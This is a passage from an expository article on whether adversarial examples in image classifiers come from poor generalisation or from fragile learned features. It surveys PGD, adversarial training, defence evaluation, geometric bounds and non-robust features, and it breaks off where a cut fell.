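# Whether adversarial examples come from poor generalisation or from gaps in learned representations, and what defences show

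## What adversarial examples are and what the two explanations claim

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Usually, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who altered randomly chosen photographs until the image classifier AlexNet labelled every one of them an ostrich. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe attacks on other kinds of data, in which a few typos fool text classifiers and changes to a couple of links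 fool networks that process graphs.

More than a decade of work has not removed the weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard image network labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to poor generalisation, meaning that the network errs on inputs its training data did not cover. Others attribute it to the features the network has learned, which are the quantities it computes from an input and uses as evidence for a label.

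### Budgets, robust accuracy and transfer

The definition needs a limit on the size of the change, because an attacker free to repaint the picture could change the correct answer too. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers measure the change with a norm, a rule that combines the changes to individual values into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

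Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attacker present. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that for the usual budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for networks with one layer. So researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far below the network's true robust accuracy.

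A white-box attacker can read the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Black-box attackers can make use of transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Attacks just large enough to fool a network trained on one half caused only 5.9% errors in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the attacks were enlarged by about 40% on average, they caused 43% errors in the second network, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. This transfer is hard to explain by accidents of one training run.

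### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most attacks use the same machinery as training. Training computes how the loss, a measure of error, changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights still, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

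$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the weights. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the image to the nearest point within budget of the original. Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss here. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A colour value that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there.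 With a single step of size ε, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation $\delta$ in $S$ that maximises the network's loss on image $x$. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}$ averages that worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $D$, and the outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses weights to minimise this average. In practice, the defender uses PGD to attack each batch of training images with the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their original labels. The attacks are recomputed each time because the weights have changed.

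The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the method made the network considerably more robust but less accurate on clean images. It also takes more computing time, sometimes up to fifty times as much as standard training, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues.

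### How small changes add up

Why should imperceptible changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with about the simplest model there is, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, the new score is

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

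and the attacker wants $w^\top\eta$ to be as large as possible while no entry of $\eta$ exceeds ε. The best choice is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$: push each input by the full budget in the direction its weight favours. Every term in the sum is then positive. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$.

A CIFAR-10 image has $n = 3{,}072$ inputs. If every weight has size $m = 0.01$ and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the chosen perturbation moves the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the sign of each change is instead picked at random, the changes mostly cancel. Their effects on the score sum to zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, about 0.017. The chosen perturbation's effect is larger by a factor of √3072, roughly 55, though both perturbations change every input by the same amount. If a logistic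 model converts the score into a probability, the chosen perturbation lowers a prediction's confidence from 70% to about 47%, which flips the label. A random perturbation with a typical effect leaves it at 69.6% or higher. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the effect of the chosen perturbation but multiplies the effect of random noise by only 1.4.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on random noise gave little protection. A deeper network trained with random ±ε changes still misclassified 86.2% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise. Adversarial training reduced this error rate to 17.9%.

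Researchers dispute how far the sum applies to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly on networks made of many linear pieces. It found that attacked images lie on different pieces from their originals, and that the networks bend more along the attack direction than along a random one, which counts against the literal claim. A looser version still holds, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe networks as approximately linear close to a typical image, which is why attacks that follow the gradient work so well. The sum explains only why a chosen perturbation works better than a random one. It takes the weights as given, while the two accounts disagree largely about how the weights came to be that way.

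### Why a defence's score can mislead

Defences are the main evidence in that argument. A defence based on a theory of the cause supports that theory if it works. But researchers have usually judged that a defence works because a particular attack failed, and attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the network is right.

Mądry and colleagues mention an early evaluation that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label. The accuracy was high because the attack, a single gradient step, was weak.

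PGD can fail too. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the network's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving the attacker with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD did little to reduce its accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

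In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these defences contained a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter meant to clean the image. Others added randomness, so that any single gradient was unreliable, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. All three methods can be countered. To get past a cleaning filter, the attacker runs it as normal but computes the gradient as if it left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. To get past randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part, exposing errors that the defences had only hidden. Adversarial training was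 among the nine and did not hide its gradients; it kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence tried some adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known tools to defeat thirteen published defences, most of which had come with adaptive evaluations. Evaluators had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed procedure would have been enough to defeat all thirteen.

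The pattern has continued with a recent defence that combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Its success would have supported the representation account. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining the parts hid the gradients, and they cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. A defence's score is useful evidence once competent people have tried and failed to break that specific defence within its stated budget.

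Two shared tools make the scores easier to compare. One is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled. It runs four attacks in turn, trying each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that ignores the scale of the model's outputs. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences.

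RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It covers CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and the larger photographs of ImageNet, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for the first two and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues say it excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because standard attacks cannot evaluate these reliably. It flags doubtful scores and lists a lower figure when an adaptive attack finds one. Its scores therefore apply to deterministic image classifiers facing small changes of a stated size, a kind of robustness that Croce and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. The leaderboard also has no entries for ordinary, undefended models, which *VanillaBench* (2026) covers. Robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy than these.

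### The two accounts

The generalisation account holds that adversarial vulnerability is error on inputs the training data did not cover, and that more or better data would in principle fix it. It includes several theories. Szegedy and colleagues proposed the first after asking how a network that generalises well could misclassify inputs that look just like the regular ones. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in pockets of extremely low probability, spread through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain one, yet nearly every test image would have one close by. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that there is no reason for separately trained networks to share such pockets. They attributed the errors to broad regions without data, into which networks confidently extend their near-linear responses. Both theories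 explain adversarial examples by how networks behave away from the training data.

The word "generalisation" has two meanings in this debate. In the textbook sense, a network generalises well if it does about as well on new samples from the same distribution as on its training set. The network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy easily generalises well by this standard. Blaming poor generalisation in this sense therefore requires arguing that an error rate of about 5% is enough to put a mistake near every image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite theoretical results of that kind for artificial data distributions. In the looser sense, generalisation means behaviour on inputs from outside the distribution. Xu and colleagues separate the study of adversarial examples from the ordinary study of generalisation because an attacked image need not follow the distribution of natural ones.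 Arguments in this area sometimes switch between the two senses, although evidence about one does not settle the other.

According to the representation account, a network is vulnerable because of which features it has learned and how it encodes them, so a fix must change the features. This account has three forms, each of which needs separate evidence.

In one form, the network relies on the wrong features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call these non-robust features. They are real patterns in the data, but not ones a person would use.

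In another form, the network lacks a feature that would distinguish two situations that differ in an important way. It therefore relies on whatever other evidence it has, and an attacker can make that evidence misleading.

In the remaining form, the network may have learned the right features, but they overlap. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition) cannot keep them fully separate, so an attacker can activate one feature through others that overlap with it.

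These labels are imprecise. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presented the linear explanation as a claim about how models respond away from their data, but it also likened trained classifiers to a "Potemkin village" and held that they had not learned the true underlying concepts, which is close to the representation account. Some theorists think adversarial examples come mostly from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, whichever features a network has. The two accounts can also both be true of one network, if it learned fragile features because its data never penalised them. The dispute is still worth having because the accounts lead to different expectations about experiments.

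### Where the predictions part

The two explanations disagree most clearly about what a perturbation contains. If adversarial examples are gaps in coverage, the perturbation that turns a dog into a "cat" should be a quirk of the network and contain no information about real cats. If the network relies on non-robust features, the perturbation is real evidence for "cat" that people don't use, and a second network should be able to learn about cats from it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which a network trained on attacked images with the attacker's labels achieved non-trivial accuracy on ordinary test images. This result bears mainly on the wrong-features form, because overlap inside one network gives no obvious reason for its perturbations to be informative about the world.

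If adversarial examples come from poor generalisation, more data should close the gap. If they come from the model learning the wrong features, more ordinary data should do little, because a feature that really predicts the label will still predict it in a larger dataset. Results from adversarial training are harder to interpret because proponents of the two explanations describe the method differently. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to asking for labels on new points and copying them from nearby images, which makes it a way of getting more data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe it as filtering the non-robust features out of the training set. Both descriptions apply to the same formula, so the success of adversarial training doesn't favour either explanation. The amount and kind of data it needs may distinguish them.

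The two explanations also predict different results for attacks that a defence was not trained on. If the defence only extends the network's coverage, the network should be safe near the new training examples and vulnerable elsewhere. If it teaches the network the right features, the network should also resist unfamiliar attacks, because those features are hard to fake by any method. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that training against ℓ∞ perturbations does not necessarily help against perturbations measured in other norms. This seems to support the generalisation account, but the representation account could also explain it if such training removes only the fragile features exposed by the chosen perturbation budget.

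The last test replaces the features that feed a network's final layer, a simple classifier, and leaves the kind of classifier and its training unchanged. If the features were at fault, the weakness should disappear. If it remains, at least part of the fault lies in the classifier or the data it learned from. An early result shows why this test needs care. Szegedy and colleagues froze the features that a large network had learned from unlabelled YouTube images and trained a simple car detector on them. Small perturbations fooled this detector too. Either the features were fragile even though no labels had shaped them, or the detector used sound features badly, and the experiment does not show which.

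## The case that adversarial examples are ordinary errors of generalisation

On the strongest version of the generalisation account, adversarial examples are the same kind of mistake as a classifier's ordinary test errors, such as the 5% of test images that a classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels. Test sets rarely include adversarial examples because their inputs are sampled at random, whereas an attacker searches for them deliberately.

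### Rare errors near every image

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples are hard to produce by chance. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, chosen for the network under attack, reduced accuracy to 0%. They therefore placed these errors in low-probability "pockets" that training data do not reach. On this view, the common practice of training on shifted or distorted copies of the images helps little, because the copies are too similar to each other to fall into many pockets.

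Their remedy was to search for the pockets and train on the examples they found. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on clean digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional regularisation. One would expect a small gain like this if the pockets were gaps in what the network had learned from its data. But the gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, so it doesn't show that better coverage of the input space was enough.

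The comparison with the rational numbers shows that errors can be rare yet close to every input. Take a classifier on the number line that is right at every irrational number and wrong at every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the error rate is zero, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this doesn't explain why training would give a deep network such a strange rule. Later work avoids the objection by dropping the strange rule, since in high dimensions a smooth, ordinary boundary can also put rare errors close to almost every input.

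### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each data point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The label is the sphere it lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

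They then attacked it with a version of PGD that keeps each altered point on its own sphere, so the correct label cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, though this does not prove that none exist.

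A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the learned weights. If the sum is below 1, the network assigns the point to the inner sphere. It is right everywhere on both spheres exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$ (about 0.59) and 1. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the $\alpha_i$. A typical point spreads its weight thinly over all 500 coordinates. Its score is then close to the plain average, which can be fine even if many individual values are wrong. An attacker moves the weight onto coordinates where $\alpha_i$ exceeds 1.

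After the network had trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 values were out of range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$. When they trained the same design on an unlimited supply of new points, every value ended up in range and the adversarial examples disappeared. This is good evidence for the generalisation account, since only the amount of data had changed. But another experiment complicates that account. When they started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. This can happen because training lowers the average loss, and errors this rare barely affect it.

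They also proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this dataset:

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, $d(E)$ is the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error, $p$ is the accuracy there (at least one half) and $n$ is the number of dimensions. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The bound holds because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. Even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator, so it is close to most points.

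Dropping the unstated constant from the formula gives the curve that Gilmer and colleagues compared with their networks. In 500 dimensions, the greatest possible average distance is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the distance. A network already at this limit can become more robust only by making fewer errors, because rearranging them cannot increase the average distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, on five different amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the limit.

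The right features can also remove the errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a feature based on which points lie within a set distance of each other. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. If the distance is set slightly above 1.41, points on the inner sphere count as neighbours and points on the outer sphere do not. A classifier using this feature needs only a modest amount of training data to make almost no errors, with or without an attacker. The bound still holds because the test error falls too, but Gilmer and colleagues needed a great deal of data to get this result without the feature.

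Error rate also constrains the distance to the nearest error less tightly for real images than for the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the images at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues made twice as many errors on clean digits, 1.4%, but its nearest errors were about 5.0 away. Robustness on MNIST can therefore improve while test error gets worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

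### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Error on noisy images may be a better clue to adversarial vulnerability than error on clean test images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the error rate under random noise to calculate how far away the nearest error should be.

Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image and lies at distance $d$. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is itself a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The noisy image therefore crosses with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. Rearranging gives

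$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, $d$ is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does, and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In three dimensions the noise has length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it has length 5.54. A classifier that withstands 99 out of 100 random changes of that length must then have an error only 0.23 away, less than a twentieth of the length of the noise. The same factor of √n separates chosen from random perturbations in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

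The formula assumes a flat boundary, which deep networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Individual images can also have errors closer than predicted. For example, noise at σ = 0.08 made a network label a panda a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong label found one at 0.024.

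One version of the result needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier with error rate μ on noisy images, at least half of those images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bound applies only to noisy images, so the argument for clean images still depends on the measured fit.

If errors on noisy images and errors on adversarial examples have one cause, a method that reduces one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, and that adversarial training improved accuracy in noise. They also tested several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden their gradients, and none of them helped with noise. But adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with severely lowered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. The adversarially trained MNIST network was also only 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise,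 compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which defeats small changes without making the network better at noisy digits. So robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are linked in many image networks, but a defence can improve robustness to attacks without improving robustness to noise.

Errors on noisy images are partly a failure to generalise in the textbook sense. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images and 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

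### How many examples robust learning needs

Adversarial training leaves a larger gap of the same kind. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that fully fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. It still classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. The network evidently had the capacity to be robust on the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

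To find out whether some cleverer method could avoid the gap, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a problem with two classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input $x$ comes from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \approx c\,d^{1/4}$$

The vector $\theta^*$ is the centre of the positive class. Its coordinates have a typical size of 1, so when $d$ is large each coordinate of $x$ is mostly noise and a classifier has to combine evidence from all of them. One training example is enough for ordinary classification, because a learner that uses $w = yx$ as its weights has an error rate of at most 1% with high probability.

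An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε makes the problem much harder. If ε is at most 1/4 and not very small, about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough to bring the robust error down to 1%. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, hardly better than guessing. (Both counts leave out constant factors.) This lower bound covers neural networks and holds regardless of computing power.

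A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Averaging $n$ examples gives weights equal to $\theta^*$ plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. On a clean input the effects of these errors mostly cancel, while the signal adds up to about $d$. An attacker chooses the signs of the perturbation so that the effects add up instead, which shifts the score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The signal is larger than this shift only if $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$, the required $n$ grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. If the number of dimensions rises a hundredfold, robust learning needs ten times as many examples for the same $\varepsilon$, while ordinary learning still needs only one example.

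The proof of the lower bound uses an attacker who has seen the same examples as the learner and computes the best estimate of $\theta^*$ from them. If there are few examples, every coordinate of this estimate is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract it from each positive input and add it to each negative one. To anyone who knows only those examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. The same pair of perturbations therefore works against every learner. This also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models with different designs, since those models all lack the same information.

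The shortage depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1, each slightly more likely than not to match a template for the class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1 and needs only one example to be robust. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference. A processing step can therefore replace extra data, as the representation account would suggest, but someone has to find one that fits the dataset.

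Later theoretical results differ on how many more examples robustness requires. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a setting where the average error under attack, with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, is at least $\tfrac12 - n/2^d$, so the number of examples must grow exponentially with the dimension. With a million examples, 27 dimensions are enough to keep the error above 49%. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) return to the Gaussian problem in *Robust Alignment* and prove that on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ extra examples can close the gap, even if they are unlabelled.

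### Why high test accuracy is no refutation

Szegedy and colleagues themselves raised the obvious objection that these networks generalise very well. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, tested a network that classified clean images accurately but got every attacked image wrong.

Defenders of the account reply that rare errors barely affect test accuracy, because it is an average. Schmidt and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are compatible with good generalisation in the textbook sense as long as they make up a small share of the distribution. In the spheres experiment, testing on 20 million points found none of the errors that lay close to typical points.

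Test images also come from the same distribution as the training images, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Ford and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network with about 95% clean accuracy averaged 76.3% on images with blur, fog, noise and similar damage. An ImageNet network they trained on noise classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression changed the images in ways that are hard to see. These failures occurred without an attacker, so the networks were less reliable than their test scores suggested.

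This reply removes the contradiction but leaves the severity of the failure partly unexplained. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues guarantees an error rate of about one half, while attacks on undefended image networks succeed almost every time. They left open whether an accurate classifier ever has to fail that often. The MNIST calculation also leaves some of the severity unexplained, because the ordinary network's errors were much closer to the test images than its error rate required.

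More data may not be enough if the training method stays the same. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, with no change to their weights. The tasks resemble the Gaussian problem, except that some features can be noisier than others. Coming within a fixed margin of the best possible error again takes one example for ordinary prediction and on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction. But when the useful features differ in variance, a transformer with ordinary training never reaches the best possible robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples, while one with adversarial training does.

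If the features vary independently and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the most accurate classifier on clean data gives that feature a weight proportional to $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. A weak feature with very little noise can therefore receive a large weight. The most robust classifier uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ instead, where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget, so it relies less on such features. More clean examples only bring an ordinary learner closer to the first set of weights, because those weights are the best for clean data.

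## The case that models learn predictive but fragile features

Kumano's transformers stay fragile under ordinary training because they give large weights to weak features with little noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers are fragile for much the same reason. Image datasets contain predictive but non-robust features, and a network trained only for accuracy uses them because its training doesn't favour ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts "dog" equally well. On this account, networks are vulnerable because they generalise well from features that people do not use.

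### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions assume two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who may add any perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ:

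$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

The infimum corresponds to the allowed perturbation that most reduces the feature's correlation with the label. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its average correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for linear features. Suppose that $f$ measures position along one direction in pixel space, and that the data have standard deviation $s$ along that direction. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift $f$ by at most $\varepsilon/s$, so

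$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

With ε = 0.5, a linear feature along a direction with $s = 5$ loses only 0.1 of its correlation, while one along a direction with $s = 0.5$ loses 1, the largest correlation any feature can have. Linear features are therefore fragile when they lie along directions in which images hardly vary.

Goh looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, and found no single direction among the natural axes of the data that was clearly both. Each fragile direction was a poor predictor, but adding many of them together produced a useful, fragile feature. For example, the sum of 400 uncorrelated features that each have a correlation of 0.02 with the label has a correlation of 0.4. Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. It includes mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a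 fragile, useless one, even though the fragile part predicts nothing.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case with two Gaussian classes, in which an ordinary classifier weights features as in Kumano's problem, by mean over variance. For small budgets, adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces each variance $v$ with

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

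where $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.137 and a variance of 1 becomes about 1.19. The low-variance feature loses about 93% of its weight and the other only 16%. Adversarial training thus acts as a preference about which features to use, a preference that the data alone would not give. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the same loss of non-robust features to a reduction in superposition.

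This account also predicts Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data. If robust training discards some of the predictive features, each image carries less usable information, so the learner needs more images. Their finding therefore doesn't favour the generalisation account over this one.

### Removing the fragile features from a dataset

If fragile features cause the weakness, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list and delete these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. This filtering network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

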